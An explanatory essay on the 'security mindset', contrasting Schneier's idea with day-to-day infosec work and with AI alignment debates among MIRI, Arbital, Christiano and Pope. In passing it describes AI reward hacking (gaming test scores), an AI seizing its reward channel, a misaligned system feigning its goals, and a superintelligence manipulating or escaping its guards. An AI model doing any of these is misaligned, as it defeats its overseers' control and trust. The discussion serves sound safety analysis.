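# The "security mindset" in AI alignment and the practice of information security

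## Two meanings of security

In 2008, Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer and writer on computer security, gave the name "security mindset" to the habit of looking at a system and asking how someone could make it fail. Since 2013, people who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence have borrowed the phrase to describe a way of thinking about AI designs. For most people who work in security, the word "security" means the routine work of a department that has a budget, handles tickets and undergoes audits. The two meanings overlap, and people in both fields have often confused them.

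### Schneier's essay

Schneier (2008) published *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional* in *Wired* on 20 March, and put it on his blog five days later as *The Security Mindset*. It begins with an ant farm, a children's toy sold without ants. The buyer writes an address on a card, and the manufacturer mails the ants there. A friend of Schneier's was surprised that ants could come by mail, but Schneier was interested that the company would send live insects to any address someone wrote on the card.

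His other example is SmartWater, a liquid with an identifier unique to its owner. The owner paints it on valuables and can later prove ownership. Schneier's first thought was to paint it on somebody else's valuables and then call the police.

Both products work as intended, but their makers assumed that the person filling in the card lives at the address, or that the person with the brush owns the television. More generally, Schneier wrote, good engineers think about how to make things work, while "the security mindset involves thinking about how things can be made to fail." People can notice weaknesses without exploiting them, but those who never think this way will miss most of them.

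Schneier suspected that the habit is much harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking, so he was curious about an undergraduate course at the University of Washington where Tadayoshi Kohno was trying to teach it. Kohno's students posted security reviews of smart pill boxes, traffic lights and dormitory locks. One student, who had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, asked who else could have driven it away.

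*The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, addresses the question of what harm a tube of ants does. Its example is that some companies sent automatic email from an address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Someone registered the domain and received everything that came back, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A careful person could have predicted that such replies might be dangerous, but it would have been safer to fix the flaw without first identifying a danger, because an attacker may be cleverer than the defender. In his own account of the security mindset, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later drew a similar distinction between blocking particular attacks and removing the assumptions that attacks exploit.

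From the first day, several readers of Schneier's essay objected that good engineers think about failure constantly. One recalled that Henry Petroski's *To Engineer Is Human*, a book on that subject, had been required reading in his first year at college. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, agreed but said that engineers mostly study failures caused by things without intelligence, such as floods, lightning and too much weight on a beam, whereas security people study an opponent who games the system on purpose. He added that the engineer is often the better person to listen to, since accidents can be orders of magnitude more common than malice. *Security is Mathematics* (2008), a reply from another blog, disputed that the mindset is peculiar to security, arguing that universities have been teaching people to question hidden assumptions for centuries.

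### Alignment

Alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what their makers intend, including systems more capable than people. Researchers do not agree on an exact definition, but according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a common one requires a system's goals, values and behaviour to match the intentions of the people who create or operate it. Scientists still know little about what coherent goals today's systems have, if any, so most current work focuses on observable behaviour and aims at "ensuring that AI behaves as intended."

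Even that is difficult, because developers train a system by scoring what it does, and the score is only a stand-in for what they want. A chatbot scored on users' approval can learn to pander to their opinions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes another case, in which an AI system found weaknesses in the way its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. Researchers call this reward hacking. It resembles the SmartWater example in that the system satisfied the letter of the rule while defeating its purpose, but here no outsider attacked anything.

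### A week in a security team

Operational information security, or "infosec", is the continuing work of protecting an organisation's systems, data and people from attackers. Following a team through a week is the easiest way to see how much this work differs from an essay about ants. The team in this example is the four security staff of an imaginary company with 600 employees, in the second week of November 2026.

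On Monday the team updates its inventory, the list of every laptop, server and cloud account that the company owns. The list doesn't match what is on the network. One unexplained server is a test machine that a developer set up before leaving the company in the spring. The developer's account still has access to the customer database, so an analyst closes the account. The analyst then spends the afternoon asking managers which of their staff still need access to which systems, but only two managers reply.

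Tuesday is Patch Tuesday, the day each month when Microsoft releases software fixes. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) reported that the November release covered 1,093 flaws, 63 of them critical. A year earlier the average was around 100 a month, and Microsoft credits advances in AI with finding so many more. Attackers were already using only one of the flaws, in the email program Outlook. *Microsoft's Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (Greig, 2026) explained that opening a specially made message file could make Outlook contact an attacker's machine without the usual warning and perhaps give away login details. The US government's cybersecurity agency gave federal bodies until the end of the month to install the fix. The imaginary company's team adopts the same deadline, though nobody has required it to. It fixes Outlook first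 and schedules most of the rest, since patches need testing and restarts and the sales department is trying to close the quarter.

The work is dull but important. *Verizon DBIR*, in Infosecurity Magazine, covers the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches. The study found that 31% of breaches over the past year began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw, up from 20% in the previous edition. This made software flaws the most common way in, ahead of stolen passwords.

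The analysts spend Wednesday on alerts. Monitoring software has flagged a login from Lisbon at three in the morning, which turns out to be a salesman on holiday, and dozens of other oddities with equally ordinary explanations. The analysts record them as "events". They are careful with the word "incident" because, as a speaker at a 2026 USENIX conference for systems engineers explained, once a company officially declares a security incident, its lawyers and compliance staff take an interest, and very possibly its board and the financial regulator do too.

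On Thursday someone in customer support forwards an email about an unpaid invoice and asks whether it is genuine. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Priorities Beyond Email* suggests that for every 20 harmless messages reported, there may be one malicious message that several employees received and only one reported, so an analyst has to check each report. Thursday's email is malicious. The analyst finds eleven other recipients, deletes the message from their mailboxes and resets the password of the man who clicked.

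The team spends Friday on the audit. The company is certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and an outside auditor will want evidence that the access reviews took place. The team collects screenshots, chases the managers who did not reply on Monday, updates the register of known risks and fills in a long questionnaire from a customer.

The company is invented, but people who do the job describe it in much the same way. In most security jobs, according to Venture in Security's *Most of the security teams' work has nothing to do with chasing advanced adversaries*, responding to attacks takes less than a tenth of the time. The rest goes to meetings, documents, budgets and explaining to colleagues why they shouldn't keep passwords in a spreadsheet. A minority of jobs consist almost entirely of responding to attacks, and they are exhausting. Most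 businesses buy security products mainly to comply with regulations. In the personal blog post *First month at Brights* (2025), a newcomer roughly divides the job into 30% watching logs and scanning for flaws, 30% audits and compliance, 25% preparing for a standard on AI risk, and 15% training colleagues and answering questions about suspicious emails. This is one person's account of one firm, but the proportions would surprise few people in the trade.

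Schneier's habit of mind would have been useful at several points in the imaginary week. Someone with that habit might have wondered months earlier what had happened to the departed developer's account, although a checklist was enough to find it eventually.

### A threat model for one laptop

Security as a way of thinking and security as a job both use the threat model, which sets out what needs protecting, who might attack it, what abilities they have, and which routes they might take. NIST's glossary entry *threat modeling*, from the US standards institute, describes the exercise as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence of a particular thing, such as a piece of data or a system. People make threat models because nobody can defend everything. *Threat model*, a short definition from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, advises people to concentrate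 on who might want their data, why, and how they might get it.

Suppose an analyst at a small research institute keeps secret files on her laptop about gaps in a country's defences against epidemics. Her threat model might look like this.

| Who might attack | What they can do | Route to the files | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief who wants to sell the laptop | Has the machine, but little skill and no interest in the files | Takes it from a train | Encrypt the disk; lock the screen automatically |
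| Criminals who email thousands of people at once | Have ready-made malicious software, but have never heard of her | A link or attachment that she opens | Install patches promptly; read no personal email on this machine |
| A curious or resentful colleague | Has a key to the office and an account on its network | An unlocked screen or a shared folder | Keep the files out of shared folders; limit who has access |
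| A foreign intelligence service | Has money, patience and knowledge of unpublished flaws | A message written for her alone, or ten minutes with the laptop in a hotel room | Keep the files on a machine that never joins a network and never travels |

The owner still has to decide which attackers in the table to defend against. EFF's *Your Security Plan* lists six questions, of which two are what to protect and from whom. The other four are how bad failure would be, how likely an attack is, how much trouble she will take to prevent it, and who her allies are. The thief is probably the most likely attacker and is easy to defeat. The intelligence service would do the most damage, and keeping it out means changing how she works every day. An encrypted laptop and some good habits are enough if she decides that no such service is interested in her, but otherwise the laptop is the wrong place for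 the files. Two competent people can agree on every technical fact and still give her opposite advice, because only one of them counts the intelligence service as a threat.

### The two communities

Files like hers are common among rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities, as is an unusual readiness to take the last row seriously. Rationalists began gathering around blogs in the late 2000s, above all LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded in 2009. They wanted to reason more accurately, and many concluded early that AI more capable than people could be disastrous. Effective altruists try to use evidence and argument to work out where their money or careers will do the most good. A large part of that movement came to rank global catastrophic risks (GCRs), meaning risks of harm on a worldwide scale, at or near the top of its priorities, with AI and engineered pandemics prominent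 among them.

That concern led them to want alignment researchers, so that advanced AI would do what its makers intended, and security staff, because a well-aligned system offers little protection if somebody steals it. Zabel and Muehlhauser, who in 2019 worked for the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder close to effective altruism, expected states and other attackers to target the leading AI projects. A theft could give the technology to malicious or careless people. It could also speed up a race between developers and leave less time for alignment work. Separately, they worried about biology, where notes made to fix a weakness can also help someone exploit it.

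The careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, followed in 2023 with *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths*, which explained that many of the organisations concerned hoped to hire people who cared about reducing the risk of catastrophe. Its 2026 career review, *AI security*, includes both meanings of security, saying that the work still resembles conventional infosec and listing a strong "security mindset" among the valuable traits.

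Some alignment researchers hold that their field needs the security mindset. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, argued this in 2013 in *AI Risk and the Security Mindset*. It complained that people proposing safe AI designs too often asked how a solution would work when they should have asked how it would fail. Critics answer that the analogy is misleading because security presupposes an enemy, and an AI system's training process is not one. Many people who defend computer systems for a living would not recognise either side's picture of their profession. They see security mainly as managing risk, which means deciding which weaknesses to repair this month with the staff and money available, and which to live with.

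The dispute also affects hiring. Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time security expert in February 2018 and had found nobody by the time Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote. Such an organisation has to decide whether it needs someone who notices how a system could be abused, someone who gets patches installed on time, or one person who can do both and would accept the job.

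## The case that alignment needs the security mindset

Writing for MIRI in 2013, Luke Muehlhauser used a single example to argue that alignment needs the security mindset. Someone had suggested that an AI very good at prediction would be safe if it only answered questions in text, giving the answer it predicted would achieve the questioner's goal. Viliam Bur, another participant in the discussion, imagined a patient asking for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that the patient will die soon whatever anyone does, and that this forecast is 99.999% reliable. It gives this answer because it predicts that the patient will then commit suicide. That would get rid of the disease at no cost, so the answer is perfect by the designers' own measure.

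Bur's AI gives the highest-scoring answer without any attack or malfunction, but its designers never asked what that answer might be. Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI looked for researchers who do ask this and who try to find ways to break a result. He added that there was no sense in being infinitely sceptical of work that might help.

Yudkowsky turned this attitude into an argument. Part of it is in *AI safety mindset*, which he and others last updated in August 2017 on the explanatory website Arbital. The rest is in two fictional dialogues he published that November, in which a philanthropist called Amber questions Coral, a computer security professional who mostly speaks for Yudkowsky.

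### Rare inputs and directed search

In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, the first of the dialogues, Amber begins by asking, reasonably, why keeping intruders out should be a separate subject when programmers already have to stop their systems from crashing. Coral answers with some arithmetic.

A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so a program that accepts one kilobyte at a time has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or more than 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of these make the program do something its designer did not intend, fewer than one input in 10²³⁰⁰ is bad. A test running at a billion random inputs a second for the age of the universe, roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, would have tried about 4 × 10²⁶ inputs. Its chance of having hit even one bad input is at most that number divided by 10²³⁰⁰, which is less than 10⁻²²⁷³.

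A tester would pass the program on this evidence. But an attacker who understands how it works doesn't have to choose inputs at random, and might find a bad one in an afternoon.

A story on Arbital shows how a search can beat chance by so much. A builder has a machine that guards a 20-character password. He keeps it in a fortress behind 12 locks and has proved mathematically that it only ever replies "Yep" or "Nope". But the program compares each guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes very slightly longer to reject a guess that starts with the right letter. An attacker can try every first letter many times, keep the one with the slowest replies, and go on to the second. If the password is all lowercase letters, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, but the attacker needs to test only 26 letters in each of 20 positions, or 520 in total,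 repeating each test many times. Researchers demonstrated a more complicated attack of this type on real web servers in 2003.

The attacker learned something from each wrong guess about where to look next. Amber concludes that security is hard because the adversary may be cleverer than the programmer. Coral replies that this is almost right: "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." She uses "optimization" to mean any process that systematically selects for particular outcomes. Such a process can push a system into states that chance would never reach, even if nobody intends harm.

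Arbital extends the argument from computer security to AI mainly through the example of AIXI, a mathematical design for a general intelligence by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. No real computer could run AIXI, but its goal is to make the number arriving on its reward channel as large as possible. Hutter imagined that AIXI's creators would control the channel and reward it for doing what they wanted. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing the channel from them. AIXI would be working as designed if it did this. Existing AI systems show a smaller version of the same behavior, called reward hacking.

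Coral's invented numbers show that passing any number of random tests is poor evidence of how a system will behave when something searches for its weak points, but they don't show that a given search will succeed. A search does no better than chance if nothing about the failures points towards the bad inputs, which is what good cryptography tries to ensure. In ordinary software, searches often succeed, as the length of Microsoft's November list of fixes suggests. For AI, whether a search succeeds depends on how often the score a system is pursuing leads towards behaviour that nobody wanted. The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Quintin Pope have both objected that training a system is not much like facing an attacker.

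### Protecting a password

Yudkowsky divides the security mindset into two skills. The first, ordinary paranoia, is imagining particular attacks and blocking each one. The second, deep security, is removing assumptions that the argument for a system's safety depends on. Coral, a character in his dialogue on the subject, explains the difference using a file that contains every user's password.

A programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines an attacker reading the file and moves it to a protected part of the disk. The system is now safe if nobody can read that part of the disk. But few people use the code that protects it, so bugs in that code may go unnoticed, and an attacker may be able to get data off the disk without going through the code.

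Amber suggests encrypting the file. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a login, so it must also store the key somewhere. Amber thinks it is still an improvement if the attacker has to steal two things. Coral asks why she doesn't use seven keys, hidden in seven places. Seven keys would reduce the risk to one in ten million only if the attacker had an independent one-in-ten chance of finding each key. Someone who has read both the encrypted file and the first key has probably found a way to read the whole disk, and will have the other keys too. The extra code for hiding the seventh key may even contain the bug that lets the attacker in.

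Coral's own solution is to store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled string that is quick to calculate from the password, but nobody knows a practical way to turn it back into the password. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file gets nothing the system will accept as a password.

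Hashing alone is not enough, because people choose bad passwords. An attacker can calculate the hashes of millions of common ones in advance and look for matches in a stolen file. So before hashing, the computer adds a random string, called a salt, to the password. In Arbital's example, the password is "rainbow" and the salt is "Q4bL", and the computer stores the salt alongside the hash of "Q4bLrainbow". The attacker's precomputed table includes the hash of "rainbow" but not the hash of this longer string.

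Hiding the password file and encrypting it both make theft harder. Hashing is a deeper solution because the system no longer depends on preventing the theft. Coral would still hide the file as a second line of defence, in case the hash function has an unpublished flaw. She also knows that an attacker might read a password from the computer's memory while the user is logging in. She thinks hashing reduces the number of things she has to be right about, but doesn't make the system perfectly safe.

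Adding parts can also make a system weaker. Arbital's example is the Enigma machine, which Germany used to encrypt messages in the Second World War. Its designers added a reflector that sent every letter back through the wheels for a second round of scrambling. The reflector made the cipher more complicated, but it also meant that no letter could be encrypted as itself, and codebreakers made great use of that. Cryptographers therefore prefer schemes simple enough to analyse mathematically, and Arbital recommends the same for AI.

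To practise deep security, Coral suggests writing down the whole argument for why a system is safe, in statements of plain fact. "Nobody can guess the password" is inadequate because it only asserts that the attacker fails. It would be better to state that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which makes it at least as hard to guess as the results of 50 coin tosses, and that no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. The limit on guesses also needs support. For example, the system might accept one guess per second on each connection, and the attacker might have fewer than 300,000 connections and give up within a month. That allows at most about 780 billion guesses. Fifty coin tosses have about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ possible outcomes, so the attacker's chance of guessing the password is less than one in a thousand.

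Writing the argument down makes it easier to see where it could go wrong. The limit of one guess per second applies only to people who are logging in. The cryptographer in Arbital's story notes that an attacker who has the hash can test guesses on thousands of graphics processors, so a trillion guesses would not take long.

Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to an AI that might improve itself overnight while its programmers slept. He proposed that the system measure its own improvement and pause after a set amount until a person had checked it. When told that an AI was unlikely to improve that fast, he answered that nobody should have to guess the speed, because the code should be safe at any speed. For similar reasons, he wanted an AI to use a newly discovered ability only after its operator had approved it. If the AI could proceed unless the operator objected, safety would depend on the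 operator being awake. The pause removes an assumption about speed but relies on the system measuring its improvement correctly. He accepted that his design might fail through some other mistake, but preferred that to a system that does harm while working as designed.

Amber never fully accepts that ordinary paranoia and deep security are different in kind, and she may be right. Hashing is the standard answer to a problem cryptographers solved long ago, so it shows what a deep solution looks like once found but gives little guidance on finding one in a new field. Coral herself doubts that advice alone can teach the skill.

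### Bridges and ciphers

People who design bridges also ask how a bridge might fall down. According to Arbital, people who design ciphers have a harder task, and the difference is easiest to see when the two tasks are written as a logician might write them:

- **Bridge:** there is a design *d* such that *d* stays up.
- **Cipher:** there is a design *d* such that, for every attack *a* that an opponent could think of, *d* survives *a*.

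Requiring a cipher to resist every attack makes it harder to design and also harder to check. Engineers can see that they have succeeded when their bridge is standing. Cryptographers have only some evidence that a cipher is secure if it has survived every attack so far, because the next attack may still work.

Arbital offers this as a metaphor. Taken literally, it understates the demands on bridges, which have to withstand every wind and load within their limits. But wind isn't aimed at a bridge's weakest bolt. Engineers can measure its force and add a safety margin, and most bridges that competent people design stay up. Most new ciphers, by contrast, fail, including one that Philip Zimmermann, who later created the encryption program PGP, invented at college in the early 1970s. He thought no intelligence agency could break it, but years later he found it in introductory textbooks as a simple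 homework exercise in codebreaking.

Cryptographers presume that any new scheme, including their own, is broken until other experts have spent years trying and failing to break it. Arbital argues that alignment researchers should do the same. An AI would apply powerful optimization to its goals, and earlier proposals for making AI safe have turned out to be incomplete, so the next one probably will too. People would also be building an AI more capable than themselves for the first time, whereas engineers have had a lot of practice building bridges.

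The inventor of a scheme is often the wrong person to find its flaws. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, once suggested that an AI would do science and create art if its goal were to get better at compressing the data from its senses. Science and art do help with that, but the AI could do far better by building devices that encrypt endless streams of zeros and then reveal the key. The data would look random until the key arrived, and then it would compress to almost nothing. Arbital guesses that Schmidhuber's mind was reluctant to look for an answer so much less attractive than art.

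MIRI had an exercise to train the opposite habit, in which it asked new researchers to write a short program that would do something useful on an infinitely powerful computer or, if they couldn't, one that would destroy the world. Senior colleagues then argued about what the program would really do. Arbital also advises asking anyone who claims expertise in AI safety which proposals they have broken, preferably in a case precise enough that nobody could dispute the flaw. This is a sensible test of whether someone can find faults, but a weaker test of whether they can build something that works.

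### Failures that look harmless

The companies in the donotreply.com case assumed that any replies would go nowhere. A programmer with ordinary paranoia might wonder whether someone would register the domain, decide it was unlikely and move on to something more urgent. Coral thinks this is the wrong question. The discovery matters to her because a belief about the system was false, and she can't tell what else depends on it. She would rather change the system so that it doesn't matter where undeliverable email ends up, perhaps by leaving the text of the original message out of the automatic reply.

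The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, treat any bug that can crash the system as a security hole, even if nobody has shown how to exploit it. Arbital compares this with NASA, which has no intelligent opponent but often gets only one chance. If engineers found that a probe's software would crash when seven planets lined up, they would fix it, even though the planets would never line up during the mission. The crash would show that the software can do something they thought impossible.

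Such care takes a lot of work. Coral estimates that OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does, because OpenBSD's developers can't review that much code so thoroughly. Arbital accepts that the makers of a word processor might reasonably wait for customers to complain.

Arbital applies this standard to AI in what it calls the Omni Test. An AI fails the test if, knowing everything and able to do anything, it would harm people or want to defeat the other safety measures. Its designers have then built the wrong AI, even if it is far too weak to hurt anyone at present. If an AI looks for harmful plans and finds none because its designers have blocked them all, they are still using computing power on a search that they hope will fail. A design that passes the test is safe however capable the AI becomes, much as a hashed password is safe whoever reads the file.

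The Omni Test is a question to ask about a design, since nobody can make an AI omnipotent and observe the result. Answering it requires knowing what the AI wants. For AIXI, the answer follows from the formula. Today's systems have no such formula because developers train them rather than specifying them. The Omni Test therefore sets a standard for AI designers but gives them no way to check whether they have met it.

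### Why the first defence is the AI's own goals

Yudkowsky and his fellow editors on Arbital see a limit to the comparison with security. They adapt a remark of Schneier's to distinguish security against a little brother, against major governments, and against a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person. They consider the last unobtainable, and add that people who did have it would struggle to know that they had it.

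With enormous effort, defenders can make files so hard for human attackers to reach over the internet that a government has to send someone to break into the house. But according to Arbital, a superintelligence might be as far above its guards as a person is above a mouse. If it can tell people things, it can probably manipulate them. Cutting its cables may not isolate it either, since a computer can produce radio signals on mobile phone frequencies through the way it uses its memory. A metal cage could block these signals, but engineers might have missed another way for the machine to communicate. A security professional asked to build an operating system that nobody could hack for a century, with the fate of the world at stake, should ask that the world's fate not depend on it.

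Arbital concludes that the first line of defence must be an AI that does not want to hurt anyone. An underground bunker lined with explosives might be a worthwhile precaution in case that defence fails, but nobody should plan to win a contest with a superintelligence. Arbital says that this rule has no close counterpart in computer security, where defenders cannot influence what their attackers want. AI developers can influence what their system wants because they create it. Most of their work with the security mindset would therefore come before any adversary exists, when they would look for ways their own design might produce one.

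### Projects with no precedent

The second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, is about the organisations that build new systems. Amber has invested in a company that has raised $100 million to build merchant drones, which will fly around countries with poor markets, buying and selling goods at prices set by machine learning. Its head, Mr Topaz, intends to think about security once he has a working prototype. When Amber asked him what would happen if somebody tricked the drones into giving money away, he replied that of course the company wouldn't program them to do that.

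Coral takes this reply as a sign that the man can only picture his system working. That might not ruin a simple website, since a careful programmer can look up the usual defences and use software that experts have already checked. The builders of a sufficiently new project have no good practice to look up and must invent it themselves, and Coral doesn't believe ordinary paranoia is enough for that.

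Amber suggests hiring an adviser. Coral thinks an adviser would have to win an argument whenever security was inconvenient, and would soon run out of goodwill. For a new secure operating system, she would want three experienced security professionals working full-time with real authority, one of them a cofounder of the company. She would also expect the work to take at least 50% or two years longer than a careless project, whichever is less, and she calls even that very optimistic. Any method that makes careful work faster can make careless work faster still, so a careful team in a race starts at a disadvantage.

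The title refers to the way Coral calculates the benefit of good advice. She puts the odds against Topaz building a secure system at 1,000,000 to 1. If she is tactful and he takes a few tips, she might improve those odds fivefold to 200,000 to 1, which would raise his chance of success from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same fivefold improvement would take a project with a 15% chance to about 47%. The chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which is almost flat at the bottom and steep in the middle, so advice is worth most to projects that were already fairly well run.

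The arithmetic is correct, but the pessimism depends on the starting figure. Coral bases her million to one on a second-hand account of Topaz's attitude, and admits that Amber may have misrepresented him. Someone who thought his chance was 5% would expect the same tips to help considerably. Coral also allows that many companies are right to fix bugs as they appear, if their products handle no money, hold no valuable data and can't injure anyone. One reader of the dialogue asked why the company couldn't put a test version online and pay people to break it, so that people would search seriously for flaws at little cost. Another replied that companies with such schemes often refuse to pay for flaws that seem unimportant to the person in charge.

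*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a later essay, extends this argument from new projects to projects that get only one try. Its opening example is Viking 1, which NASA landed on Mars in the 1970s. The engineers knew that nobody could repair it there, so they built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to help with its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. This mistake destroyed the mechanism they had built for correcting mistakes. Viking 1 had by then worked on Mars for six years, so the example also shows how much a good repair mechanism can achieve before it fails. According to the essay, the underlying problem remained because the probe was always out of reach.

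### A practitioner's endorsement

Yudkowsky is not a security professional, and Coral is his invention, so support from someone who works in security makes his argument somewhat more credible. elspood (2022) wrote *Security Mindset* under a pseudonym after more than 20 years of attacking and defending computer systems for a living, and believed that the lessons of that work apply to alignment.

One of elspood's clients shows the difference between ordinary paranoia and deep security in practice. The client hired elspood every year to test its website, and every year the site had the same flaw, which let an attacker type code into a form and have it run in other people's browsers. The client's programmers kept writing increasingly complicated filters to block whatever text elspood had used the last time. The proper fix was to change how the site displayed text, so that browsers would never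 treat it as code.

Yet elspood draws a more patient lesson from it than Coral might. elspood argues that lists of known attacks are useless as a defence, but that people should make them anyway, because the software industry needed many examples of this flaw before anyone understood the right solution. Alignment researchers may not get as many examples if the first serious failure is fatal, although reward hacking in present systems does give them some real, milder ones.

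For every feature a team planned, elspood asked for at least three "abuser stories" about how someone might misuse it, such as a customer who tries to pay minus $100 hoping for a refund. The best predictor of how many security defects an organisation had was how much its leaders supported security work. One employer threatened to dismiss any developer who closed a security defect without fixing it. This agrees with Coral's view that security people need authority.

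After a decade of trying to fix flaws one by one, elspood spent years looking for ways to make whole classes of them impossible, but found workable methods for only about 80% of the flaws in web applications. These methods often involved taking dangerous functions away from programmers, and elspood doubted that AI researchers would accept that. elspood concludes that the industry still can't secure software, even though doing so is probably several orders of magnitude easier than alignment.

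The post's claims about software draw on elspood's long experience, but its comparison with alignment is a guess, which elspood calls an intuition. The post's 369 points on LessWrong show that readers interested in alignment welcomed the argument. They don't show whether other people in security agree with it.

### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, brought the comparison to a wider public in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Its tenth chapter, "A Cursed Problem", is about what makes some engineering problems so hard, and *Resources for Chapter 10*, on the book's website, discusses how much historical comparisons can tell us.

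*IABIED Book Review*, a detailed summary of the book and its critics, describes three fields that the book uses to illustrate the difficulty of alignment. Space probes show the problem of being unable to repair something after launch. Nuclear reactors show how hard it is to control processes that feed on themselves, run faster than people can react and leave little room for error. Computer security adds an intelligent adversary who looks for flaws on purpose while the designers are still dealing with ordinary mistakes.

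Summarised like this, the security comparison is narrower than Coral's. She said that optimization mattered more than the adversary, so her argument covers an AI's training as well as what it might do later. A superintelligence that already had the wrong goals would certainly be an adversary. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why training would give it the wrong goals mainly by comparing training with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who use contraception.

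## The objection that training is not an attacker

Security practitioners plan against an attacker who wants to get in, but when developers train an AI system, there is at first no attacker. The system makes many attempts at a task, a grader (often another program) scores them, and the training process adjusts the system so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more likely. Critics of applying the security mindset to AI alignment think this process is too unlike an attacker for lessons about attackers to carry over. Supporters answer that any strong search for a high score will find the same sorts of flaw that an attacker would. For years both sides argued from analogies, but since 2025 they have also been able to cite experiments.

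### Two ways to dislike the result

Paul Christiano raised the objection early, in comments under Arbital's page on the AI safety mindset. He was willing to assume that a system built to maximise something might maximise it very well, but he thought it much more speculative to assume that gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network through many small corrections, might produce a malicious superintelligence whenever it did something impressive. He wanted to separate the two assumptions so that arguments about the second would not distract from the first.

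He then described two failures. Developers may optimise a system for X, get X, and find that they don't like it. Schmidhuber's art-loving AI would fail like this, since endless encrypted zeros really are the best thing to compress. Or developers may optimise for X and get an agent that pursues another goal, Y, which happened to correlate with X during training. Christiano expected most serious people to accept that this second failure is a problem, and perhaps that it is the usual outcome. But he didn't think they would agree that it resembles a security problem, and he complained to Yudkowsky that "you just assert it."

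Yudkowsky answered that he had only claimed that the two fields are hard for some of the same reasons. When developers get what they asked for instead of what they wanted, they have failed to foresee the option that scores highest, so their own search is competing with the AI's. If they notice a bad option and forbid it, the AI moves to the nearest option they haven't forbidden, which may be almost as bad. Web programmers were in much the same position when they kept filtering out whatever text elspood had used the year before.

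Yudkowsky thought developers would get an agent that wants Y by default. Even in Go, which has exact rules, a trained program learns a target that is only related to winning, and its developers have to work to make the two match. He saw two links to cryptography. A sufficiently advanced system that wants Y may pretend to want X. Also, developers who have removed every known difference between X and Y still don't know what remains, so they should write down their reasoning and let others attack it, as cryptographers do.

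Letting other people attack the reasoning is good advice in any field where mistakes are hard to see, not only in security. The point about pretence makes the comparison with security fit closely, but only for a system that already has the wrong goal and can hide it. Christiano was asking why the process that produces such a system should resemble an attack.

### Which failure to work on

In another comment on Arbital, Christiano also pointed out that recommending the security mindset usually implies a claim about trade-offs. A bank that reviews its code twice pays for extra work and hopes for fewer break-ins. Alignment researchers instead had to choose which problems to work on, because the existing proposals for controlling AI had so many. Some problems would make a proposal unworkable even if nothing subtle went wrong, for example by making AI systems 100 times as expensive to run. Others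 looked troubling mainly to someone with the security mindset. Christiano worked mostly on the first group and MIRI on the second. Work on one left less time for the other, so MIRI needed to show that its problems were more likely to be fatal, or easier to fix. He thought its arguments for this relied on implausible claims about how suddenly AI would advance.

He guessed that cryptography had once been in a similar state, when cryptographers first had to find ideas that could support secure communication in practice. He planned to be fairly unconservative at first and to move towards the security mindset once alignment researchers understood which approaches might work.

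This makes part of the dispute a question of timing. Developers now have methods that work well enough to sell, including training on people's ratings of a system's answers, which Christiano helped to develop. By his own plan, they should already be moving towards the security mindset. However, his account of cryptography is only a guess, and Zimmermann's college cipher was practical too, even though it was insecure.

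### Laws that do not think back

Quintin Pope put the objection more sharply in 2023, in a point-by-point reply to an interview with Yudkowsky. He argued that the laws governing how a network changes during training do not "think back" as an intruder does. He agreed that a misaligned AI would think back once it existed, and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. But giving an AI good values comes earlier, and he thought the security mindset would be a terrible way to raise a child to have good values.

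One reader suggested that Pope look into childproofing. Parents lock the cupboard under the sink because a toddler will eventually try the door, even though the toddler means no harm. The reader accepted that training is neutral and isn't trying to trick anyone, but argued that it is still a search through possible programs for one that scores well on the examples it has, and that developers need to think about what such a search will find. By the end, Pope and the reader mainly disagreed about how many of the combinations of scoring rule and training examples that developers might choose would produce an adversary.

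They also argued about ice cream. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar and fat because these were signs of good food, and people now use that taste to choose desserts. Yudkowsky treats this as a case of selecting for one thing and getting another. Pope thought the mechanism was straightforward. Someone eats ice cream, the brain's reward circuits respond, and the person wants more. Without that first reward there would be no craving, so he concluded that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions. He admitted that this isn't easy, because modern training often uses a learned reward function, and its creators don't know exactly what it rewards. The reader still thought he was assuming the problem away, since anyone able to reward only the right actions would already have solved most of it.

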